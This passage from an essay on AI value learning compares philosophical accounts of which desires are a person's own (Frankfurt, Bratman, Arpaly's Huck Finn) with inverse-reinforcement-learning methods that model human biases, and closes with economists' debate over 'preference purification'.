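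The philosopher Michael Bratman, who had earlier developed a theory of intentions as parts of plans, accepts Watson's objection but keeps the idea of levels. According to a review of his book *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he replaces Frankfurt's higher-order desires with self-governing policies, which are general plans about how much weight to give various considerations in deciding what to do. For example, a man might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge.

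Bratman bases the authority of such policies on John Locke's account of personal identity, in which certain psychological connections make someone the same person over time. A memory refers back to the person who had the experience, and an intention refers forward to the person who will carry it out. Beliefs and desires may last as long but don't have to include such a reference. Policies therefore help make someone the same person over time, so when a policy controls a desire, the person controls it. *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* (de Mello Ribeiro, 2022) adds that policies, unlike desires, are subject to rational demands such as consistency. Someone can want both to stay and to leave without making a mistake, but can't sensibly plan to do both.

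The review questions whether one kind of policy can do everything Bratman asks of it. A man who gives no weight to his desire for revenge might still act on the thought that revenge is justified, because that thought is not about his desire. The review also criticises the book for offering little defence of the Lockean theory. Even if the theory is right, it shows only that policies hold a life together. The father in the last section who is ashamed of being tender with his son may have kept to a policy against tenderness for thirty years, and a helper could still wonder whether that is what he wants.

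### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has a well-known case of someone who disowns a drive that readers think he should keep. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report him. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck means to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and he says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames weakness and a bad upbringing.

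The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck protects Jim for the right reasons, and not just because he loses his nerve. In the weeks on the raft, Huck has talked with Jim about his hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person like himself. This moves him to protect Jim, although he never draws the moral conclusion from it. On her reading, Huck acts well while sincerely judging that he acts badly, and his loyalty expresses what he cares about more faithfully than his judgement does.

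Part of the example's force comes from readers' certainty that slavery is wrong, and a drive can be good without being what the person wants. Arpaly's example of Emily avoids this problem. Emily firmly believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and miserable and eventually leaves. Her feelings respond to good evidence that the programme doesn't suit her, but she has never put that evidence together in her mind, and she thinks she is being irrational. A helper that treated her restlessness as a bias would keep her in the programme.

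The self-model definition classes Huck's loyalty as a bias if the helper consults him in the canoe. His view of himself guides his behaviour, since it is why he is paddling away from the raft. He notices his reluctance and struggles against it, and is wrong only about its cause, which he takes to be weakness rather than friendship. If the helper had offered to report Jim so that Huck didn't have to face the men himself, Huck might well have accepted, and the helper would then have helped return Jim to slavery.

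The helper might reach a different answer by looking at another part of Huck's self-model. After the men leave, Huck imagines having given Jim up and realises he would feel just as bad as he does now. In his later research agenda, Armstrong looks for the situations a person models as better or worse. Huck's thought is some evidence that he models Jim's capture as worse, or at least no better.

Armstrong's 2018 scheme of weights doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose "I care about Jim" has a weight of 80 and endorses Jim's safety, while "helping a runaway is wrong" has a weight of 60 and endorses the opposite. Jim's safety wins by 80 to 60. But the machine might also record the second statement as a rejection of the first. The first statement's weight is then 20 when the second comes before it and 80 when it doesn't, for an average of 50. Jim's safety now loses by 60 to 50, because the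 machine has counted Huck's conscience once against Jim's safety and again against Huck's care for Jim.

### What defenders of endorsement can answer

Frankfurt's defenders can reply that a person can disapprove of a drive without wanting it to lose. Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, and that people may form them on any basis or none. Later in the novel, Huck writes to Jim's owner to say where Jim is, and at first he feels washed clean. Then he remembers their journey together, tears up the letter and decides to go to hell. He now wants his friendship to win, even though he still thinks it wicked. A helper that looked for his second-order volition rather than his moral opinion would get the right answer here. But in the earlier canoe scene Huck wants his conscience to win, so this defence covers only the later one.

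Watson's account suggests that Huck's conscience may not be one of his values. Watson describes people whose upbringing leaves them averse to divorce even after they no longer see any reason to stay married. Such attitudes come with guilt and moral language, but he doesn't count them as values because they are independent of the person's own judgement. This description would fit Huck's conscience if he had begun to doubt what his town taught him. But he hasn't, and if asked in a calm moment to describe a decent life, he would probably describe one in which people return runaways.

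Bratman's policies fit Huck rather better. After the men have gone, Huck resolves that in future he won't bother about right and wrong but will do whatever comes handiest. That is roughly a policy of giving his conscience no weight. Bratman wants people to be able to value things out of proportion to how good they believe them to be, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why this isn't irrational. Its example is a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than that of their own child, but has a policy of putting their own child first. Most people would still regard the parent's love as a value. But Huck makes his resolution only after he has acted on his loyalty, so the policy can't explain why the loyalty was his in the first place.

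A defender could also appeal to what Huck would endorse if he knew more, but this raises the difficulties with idealised advisers. Or a helper could give up endorsement as the test. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues that autonomy depends on responsiveness to reasons, which would favour Huck's loyalty and Emily's restlessness over their judgements. But the helper must then know which reasons are good, and someone who already knew that about a person would have much less need to learn the person's values.

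Caring may be a more useful test. Agnieszka Jaworska, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes caring as a complex structure of many separate emotions, and thinks it is a sufficient basis for having a self. Huck's loyalty has this kind of structure. He enjoys Jim's company, is ashamed after playing a cruel trick on him, and remembers small kindnesses when he is about to betray him. A helper can look for such connections without deciding whether Huck is right about slavery. They aren't decisive, since a long addiction also becomes connected to friends, routines and memories, but they give the helper a reason to doubt Huck's judgment of himself. It therefore seems best to treat endorsement as strong but not conclusive evidence that a drive is the agent's own, which would be a real change to Armstrong's definition.

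### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

The philosophers mostly take a person's stance towards a desire as given. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, tries to explain it. He thinks that things seem good or bad to people, including thoughts about themselves. Chocolate may seem good to someone, while the thought "myself eating chocolate" may seem good or bad. If both seem good, the person says "I want chocolate", but if the thought seems bad, the person describes an urge that comes over them from outside.

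Two drug users might therefore describe the same pull differently. One says the drug is awesome, and the other says it is hijacking his brain's reward system. The first will tend to plan how to get more of the drug, and the second won't. This difference need not come from insight into what they truly want. The second man may dislike thinking of himself as a user because of what other people would think, and this dislike makes the craving feel foreign to him. Byrnes mentions someone whose allergy pill makes them more and more tired. At first the tiredness seems like something the pill is doing to them. Later they say "screw it, I'm going to sleep", and the same tiredness has become their own desire to sleep.

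If Byrnes is right, ownership is itself the product of a drive, so Watson's complaint about extra contenders applies to the feeling that a desire is "mine". The account also predicts that Huck would disown his loyalty to Jim. Jim's safety seems good to him, but the thought of being a boy who helped a runaway seems bad, because everyone he grew up with would despise such a boy. Endorsement may still be useful as evidence, since it at least affects planning, as a self-model must if a helper is to take it seriously. But Byrnes's account does not support the hope that disowning a craving reveals a deeper self.

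John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI alignment, treat felt reward as evidence people use to learn what they value. If an evening of singing feels good to someone, that is some reason for them to think they value singing. A second explanation for the feeling can weaken this evidence. Discussing their view, a commenter raised the case of a sadist who feels pleasure when he hurts people but avoids doing it. The reply was that his pleasure might have two independent causes, a hardwired response and a real value. If he becomes sure that he has the hardwired response, he has less reason to think he values hurting people.

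Suppose each cause initially has a probability of 20%, and the sadist feels pleasure if and only if at least one is present. The probability of pleasure is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Once he has felt it, the probability that he values hurting people rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.36, or about 56%. If he then learns for certain that he has the hardwired response, that probability drops back to 20%, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

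The probability that he values hurting people returns to where it started. Learning that the response is hardwired cancels the evidence from his pleasure, but it isn't evidence that he doesn't value hurting people. That has to come from elsewhere, such as his wish for other people to be happy. A liking for sugar is probably hardwired too, and few people conclude from this that they don't really like sweet things. The calculation can't determine whether a brain mechanism explains a value away or is simply how the brain produces it, so this judgment requires a normative assumption as well.

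On this view, a person can be wrong about their own values. Huck blames his reluctance to turn Jim in on a bad upbringing, and so dismisses good evidence that he cares about Jim. A better-informed observer would accept that evidence and discount Huck's guilt as a product of the town that raised him.

Byrnes and the defenders of this view agree on much of the psychology. One defender replied to him that people's models of the world include themselves, so people would naturally assign separate values to a thing and to themselves pursuing it. Byrnes objects more strongly to the idea that a drug user recognises some of his rewards as unreliable data. He thinks this credits the user's free will with a discovery, when the user may have called the reward unreliable only because he dislikes what it makes him do.

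### The character and the player

Sarah Constantin, an essayist, compares the mind to a role-playing game. The character is everything a person consciously experiences, including the reasons they give for what they do. The player is the unconscious process that shapes the character and has purposes the character doesn't know about. If the player produces both a person's desires and their opinions of those desires, someone trying to help that person might look to the player for the person's real values.

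In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala argues that a person's choices are a poor definition of their values. He describes an experiment in which children point at a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and tentatively suggests that liking is the better guide to values. A test based on liking would work even for Frankfurt's wantons, who have no second-order volitions.

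Later, in an online essay, he objected that everything in Armstrong's agenda belongs to the character, including the meta-preferences. For example, someone may wish to be more generous only because their brain has learned that generosity wins admiration. Byrnes replied that choosing whose values to serve is a normative assumption and that, speaking as a character, he didn't particularly care what the player wanted. This is a fair answer, if a limited one. People who learn that they became kind in order to be liked don't usually decide that being liked matters more to them than being kind.

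The response to Byrnes used a deliberately silly example. Somebody sincerely wants the world to contain as much cheesecake as possible, because they feel unsafe and part of their brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. A machine acts on the conscious wish and fills the world with cheesecake, but the person feels no safer.

The case is awkward for the self-model definition, but the player is hardly a better source of values. The person who raised the objection admitted that the player might have nothing worth calling values, any more than a neuron values firing. The player is a learning process with no notion of survival or of a life going well, and it keeps changing the character, as when people want different things after the birth of a first child. One commenter suggested that a helper could satisfy the player with pleasure and then serve the character's wishes about the world.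 But pleasure may not satisfy the player, since some experienced meditators can enter states of intense pleasure more or less at will, and many of them don't bother to do it very often.

Another commenter thought the division itself was wrong, because the idea that cheesecake will bring safety is learned and so belongs with the person's other beliefs about the world. The person could probably uncover it by asking themselves what they expected the cheesecake to do. A helper could then treat them much as Armstrong's agenda treats the man who wrongly thinks a relationship would make him happy, and help them feel safe instead. But that man knows why he wants the relationship, whereas the cheesecake lover, if asked, would talk about cheesecake, so the helper would have to suspect the fear before it knew what to ask.

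## Letting an observer model the biases

A helper that suspects a hidden fear behind someone's wish for cheesecake is relying on its own theory of how people go wrong, because the person has never mentioned a fear. One rival to Armstrong's definition relies mainly on such theories. The helper's designers describe how people's choices depart from what they want, and the helper uses that description to infer what a person wants from what they choose. It doesn't need the person's own opinion about which of their drives are biases.

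Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a version of this approach for two failings, false beliefs and inconsistent impatience. Like Steiner, they mention a smoker, one who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

### Present bias

Present bias is the extra weight people give to rewards they can have immediately. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, some of them change their minds and take the $100.

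Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern. In its simplest form, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. So $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, much less than $100 in hand. When the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait. Someone who discounted exponentially, by the same percentage for every day of delay, would never reverse their choice like this.

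Most people discount a reward by far less than half for one day's delay, so Evans and colleagues use the discount factor 1/(1 + kd), where a small k means mild impatience.

### Two routes to lunch

An agent may or may not know that it has present bias. Evans and colleagues compare a naive agent, Alice, with a sophisticated one, Beth. Alice expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. Beth correctly predicts that her later self will find nearby treats more tempting.

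Both agents move around a small town, drawn as a grid, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The shortest way to the café passes the farther doughnut shop. Each meal has one value when the agent arrives and another a step later, so a treat can be tempting and still turn out badly.

Some made-up numbers show what happens. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, for a total of 2, while the café meal is worth 4 at each step, for a total of 8. With k = 1, the options look like this:

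| Where the agent is | Option | Steps away | Value at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nearer doughnut shop | 4 | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 |
| At the start | Farther doughnut shop | 5 | 10/6 − 8/7 = 0.52 |
| At the start | Café, short route | 7 | 4/8 + 4/9 = 0.94 |
| At the start | Café, detour | 9 | 4/10 + 4/11 = 0.76 |
| Beside the farther doughnut shop | Doughnut | 1 | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 |
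| Beside the farther doughnut shop | Café | 3 | 4/4 + 4/5 = 1.80 |

Alice sets off for the café by the short route because that plan has the highest value, 0.94. Once she is beside the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 2.33 and the café at 1.80, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, so she compares the detour, at 0.76, with the nearer doughnut shop, at 0.67, and takes the detour. If roadworks closed the detour, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, since she would end up eating a doughnut anyway.

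An observer who sees only the routes can learn about both tastes and impatience. Alice's route makes little sense for a consistent agent who knows the town, since such an agent would either buy a doughnut at the nearer shop or keep walking to the café. Naive impatience explains the route, but only if she wants the café enough to set out for it and not enough to walk past the doughnuts. If the value of the café meal is split equally between the two steps and everything else stays the same, its total must lie between about 5.6 and 10.4. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 7 and 10.4, because she would have settled for the nearer doughnut shop if the total were below 7 and could have trusted herself on the short route if it were above 10.4.

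A real observer doesn't know k, so the method of Evans and colleagues compares many possible agents. Each has its own tastes, beliefs, degree of impatience and tendency to choose at random, and is either naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. The program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each agent is given that route. Several explanations usually remain plausible. Alice may be erratic, or she may not know that the nearer doughnut shop is open. Beth may have been walking to the noodle shop and found it closed.

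The method can also infer that an agent prefers the option it chooses less often. In one example, an agent eats doughnuts at two of three lunches and takes the detour to the café for the other. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version that doesn't model present bias infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as random.

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by asking people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it choose the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The program and the participants had the same top three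 explanations, but both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above present bias. Present bias therefore seems to be a natural explanation mainly when people already have reason to think that the agent prefers the café.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of the judgements favoured the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split and only weakly supports the program's 0.59.

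The experiments show that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, at least in simple cases. They can't show that either interpretation is correct, because Alice and Beth are just lines on a map, with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

### The self-model as evidence

Alice and Beth differ only in their self-models. Alice's is wrong in much the same way as the self-model of Armstrong's anchoring agent, which takes a bus to buy something it will then refuse to pay for. The observer needs Alice's false expectation to explain why she walked towards the café, and Beth's correct expectation to explain why she took a detour.

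But the observer doesn't take the agents' reward functions from these self-models. The researchers assigned discounting to the planner, so the program treats the undiscounted total as what an agent really wants. That total is 8 for the café and 2 for a doughnut. When Alice sets off, she values the café at 0.94 and the nearest doughnut at 0.67, yet the observer concludes that she wants the café four times as much as a doughnut.

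The two approaches give different answers for someone who approves of his own impatience. Suppose Carl knows that he always stops for doughnuts, thinks life is too short to plan lunch, and would be sorry to become more prudent. On Armstrong's definition, his impatience is one of his values. An observer using the program would still treat it as a bias and steer him to the café.

Letting an observer model the biases works better than the self-model definition when people misjudge themselves. Emily, the chemistry student who thinks her wish to leave her doctorate is irrational, may have a false belief about what suits her, and an observer can include that possibility in its model. Under the self-model definition, her wish counts as irrational because she thinks it is.

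### Learning the biases from data

Alice's case is easy because the researchers knew which bias to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer that can model only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A helper acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy starting again.

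Shah and colleagues asked whether a machine could avoid such mistakes by learning the planner from data. No amount of behaviour can identify both a planner and a reward function, so they added assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people may have special habits for particular tasks. It also doesn't rule out that the person is pursuing the opposite of what they want, so the researchers tried either giving the machine some tasks in which the person's rewards were already known or assuming that the person plans nearly optimally.

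They tested both on simulated agents moving around randomly generated mazes. Six of the agents planned without noise: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping off course. The other six were noisy versions of these. The machine represented the planner with a neural network whose structure imitates the steps of planning.

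When the rewards in 7,000 mazes were known, the network used those mazes to learn how an agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, it trained on a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together to fit 8,000 examples of the agent's behaviour.

The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards. Averaged over each group of agents, the scores as percentages of the maximum were:

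| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes good planning with random errors | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that learns the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| The same network without the near-optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
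| Exact planning calculation, assuming near-perfect planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the harm from using a neural network as the planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This fits the results for agents without noise, where an exact calculation scored 96% despite ignoring their biases, but not the results for noisy agents, where the same calculation did far worse than the networks that learned the biases.

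The network without the near-optimal start recovered almost none of the reward, but it predicted behaviour better. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal. A designer choosing between the two on predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worse at recovering the reward.

These results date from 2019, and better networks could reduce the drawbacks of approximate planning. They would still need known rewards or an assumption that people plan fairly well.

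### When the model of the bias is wrong

Any description of human biases will be wrong somewhere, so how well the approach works depends on how much harm an error does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They inferred each agent's rewards using either a correct or an incorrect model of how it planned.

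An observer that treats a biased agent as rational apart from random errors could end up with a worse estimate of the agent's values than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer that assumes the agent saw both will conclude that the larger reward can't be worth much to the agent.

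An observer with a roughly correct model of the bias did much better. In many cases it only had to assume the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It could also confuse two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon, and still do better than if it assumed random errors.

Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever the rewards were, while a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. The observer learned almost nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, but watching the most short-sighted one was on average about as useful as ruling out two of the four reward functions. Beth's detour is informative for a similar reason. An agent who felt no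 temptation would have taken the short route however much it liked doughnuts, as long as it liked the café more.

All of this was in simulation, with biases the researchers had written themselves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first found that a more accurate model of a person does not always give a more accurate estimate of their reward. When actions can vary continuously, an observer can get a person's rewards badly wrong even if the person's behaviour differs only very slightly from the model. Their example is contrived, because the person has to deviate from the model on exactly the actions that the observer happens to see.

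Their second answer was more hopeful. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour,

where a larger c means that behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. The main condition roughly says that once an improvement in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further improvement can't make it more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this condition, but the biases they simulated behaved as the bound predicts.

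The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed good piloting misjudged where the players were trying to land, and its error shrank as the researchers blended more of the players' actual habits into its model. The researchers could check the observer's estimates here because the game fixed the location of the pad.

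Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached more pessimistic conclusions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that an observer who assumes perfect planning has no guarantee of recovering the right goals if that assumption is wrong in any way. An observer who allows for random errors will infer a reward function that recommends the right behaviour, as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. But present bias breaks this condition beside the doughnut shop, where Alice usually goes in even though that isn't her best action.

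Both kinds of observer also have to know how much the person discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a tiny mistake about this can be serious. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer with any error in the discount rate, however small, cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the person's true one. At 0.5, the two functions are almost unrelated.

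The cyclist from the start of the report shows why. A reward for entering the park and a penalty for leaving it cancel only if the penalty is discounted correctly for the delay. Suppose that crossing the park takes a minute, and that she values a reward one minute away at 99% of its full value, while her navigation app assumes 98%. Suppose also that we add 980,000 to her reward for entering the park and subtract 1,000,000 for leaving it. At 98%, the later loss is worth exactly 980,000 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel under the app's assumption and the app can't rule them out. At 99%, the loss is worth 990,000, so crossing the park gives her a net loss of 10,000. That is far larger than the 4 points she gets for a quiet ride, so a helper that adopted this reward function and planned with her real discount rate would keep her out of a park she likes.

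A sensible app would never guess such enormous numbers. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these failures, but the designers would have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity that the cyclist's case depends on. Their other criticism is that Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain numerical distance between reward functions. By that measure, a very small reward function is close to its own negative, although the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other.

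The two sets of results are compatible, since Hong and colleagues describe the average case when their conditions hold, while Skalse and Abate describe what cannot be guaranteed. Good average results may be enough for an app that suggests cycle routes, but they are less reassuring for a helper that will act in unfamiliar settings, where small errors in a reward function can have large effects. Skalse and Abate say it is still an open question whether hyperbolic discounters are equally vulnerable. Evans and colleagues' program assumes the shape of the discount curve, but it at least estimates the strength of the discounting along with the tastes.

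### From mazes to traffic and language

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extend these methods to richer settings and infer biases in what a person pays attention to. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may care little about her safety or may not have noticed her, and standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for the second explanation. Banerjee and colleagues combine a model of human attention with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. They test the method on real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers whose attention they infer are artificial agents, so the researchers can know the agents' true biases.

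Other researchers have applied language models to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines these models with inverse planning, the kind of backwards reasoning that Evans and colleagues used. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses language to build models of rational agents as needed.

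Evans and colleagues had to list in advance every belief, taste and bias that their program could test. A language model could instead generate explanations that nobody had listed, such as that Alice went into the doughnut shop to get out of the rain, and a planning calculation could then check how well each one fits her route.

But a language model has learned from human writing which explanations sound plausible, including which drives people usually describe as weaknesses. If it proposes that Alice gave in to temptation, that explanation already assumes that her liking for doughnuts is something to resist. This assumption is much harder to find than the discounting formula in the program of Evans and colleagues, which anyone can read and dispute. It might also change if the same lunch were described slightly differently.

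### Whose judgement decides

An advocate of the self-model definition can object that this approach still needs a normative assumption, which the modeller now makes. Evans and colleagues decided that impatience was a bias and that a taste for doughnuts was not. Shah and colleagues had to supply known rewards or start from a model of the agent as near-optimal. In the simulations, the researchers coded the rewards and the biases separately, so there was a fact about which was which.

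Nobody has written such code for a real person, which Chan and colleagues give as their reason for using simulations. They could have asked people to state their reward functions and compared the answers with what the observer inferred. But to trust the answers, they would have had to assume which irrationalities affected what people said, and the experiment would not have revealed a wrong assumption.

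The modeller can reply that an assumption written into a program is at least explicit, and that much of it is testable. For example, the naive and sophisticated models differ in what they predict Alice and Beth will do when the detour closes. Researchers can also change the discounting formula, see which conclusions change, and drop a formula that predicts badly. The self-model definition allows fewer such checks until somebody finds a reliable way to read a self-model.

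This is a good reply as far as the psychology goes. Experiments can show how impatient Alice is and whether she expects it, but not that her impatience is a bias. A critic could describe her as a series of selves, each of whom truly wants the treat in front of her, and predict the same steps. To answer the critic, a modeller would probably point to Beth's detour, or to Alice's annoyance with herself after lunch. Evans and colleagues similarly introduce their smoker as a man who wishes to quit and regrets smoking, without which he might be like Carl.

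## The view that there is no hidden set of true preferences

Most of the approaches so far assume that a person wants something definite and that the difficulty is finding out what it is. Some economists and philosophers doubt this assumption. The simplified anchoring agent has a fixed worth, V, in its formula, so an observer who subtracts the number's influence is left with V. But the business students whose offers for a keyboard rose with their social security numbers may have had no such fixed worth in mind, so removing every influence that looks irrelevant may leave nothing that determines a price.

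Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs that raises the same doubt. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug and asked at which prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Every student went home with either a mug or money, so already holding the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

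### Subtracting the errors

Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure how policies affect people's well-being when people choose less consistently than standard economic theory assumes. Many economists in the field practise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on with correct reasoning. In *Nudge*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

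Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed subtracting the patient's biases by fitting a model to the answers, with parameters for how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more losses weigh than gains. The doctor then resets these parameters to the values a consistent reasoner would have and follows the corrected model. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they infer rewards through a model of human biases.

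Infante and colleagues agree that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks, but there is no similar way to rank a mug against $5, or an apple against a Mars bar.

### A rational agent inside the person

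According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell supplies faulty information, poor calculations and weak willpower. They argue that the method works only if everyone has a capacity for error-free reasoning that produces complete preferences, unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation. They don't accuse economists of believing that this inner agent actually exists.

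They find no psychological support for this capacity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic thinking, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences on its own, as it would have to if it were the inner agent. Kahneman also argued that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

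In one thought experiment, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't work out from this how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and no known procedure settles that for him. If his reasons leave the question open, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. So removing all of Joe's errors need not remove his inconsistency. SuperReasoner could make himself consistent by adopting an arbitrary ranking, but it would be odd to describe that ranking as what Joe had wanted all along.

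The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern rational choice theory, found an inconsistency in his own preferences. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. His theory forbids this combination, so he imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he picked, so he ignored them. Both decisions then depended on whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

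Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only found a third inclination and let it overrule one of the others. A different series of reflections might have led him to a different answer. It is also unclear what the error was. The doctor's method would trace it to distorted probabilities, but people who face these gambles read the probabilities on the page and could repeat them correctly if asked.

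This is a strong argument about cases where a person's reasons don't settle which option to choose, but it doesn't show that they never do. Someone who buys the wrong train ticket because two stations have similar names has made a mistake by any standard, and we can say so without assuming an inner agent.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that economists can sometimes identify a purified preference without supposing an inner agent. He does not think well-being consists in satisfying preferences, but he thinks undistorted preferences can be good evidence about it. His suggestions included running experiments that present the options without bias and looking at what matters most to the person. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and taking the cake was a mistake.

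Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer both suggestions in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method looks biased, yet for some pairs people systematically choose one option and put a higher price on the other.

In their fuller version of the example, Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. When he is hungry and facing the cake in the cafeteria, he weighs these and chooses cake. Later, in front of a mirror, he is no longer hungry, notices his waistline and regrets the choice. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that. An observer who calls the cake a mistake has to assume that Joe's judgement at the mirror, not his judgement in the cafeteria, reflects what he really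 prefers.

There is some evidence that moods and surroundings shift the balance in this way. In a 1998 field experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose just after lunch.

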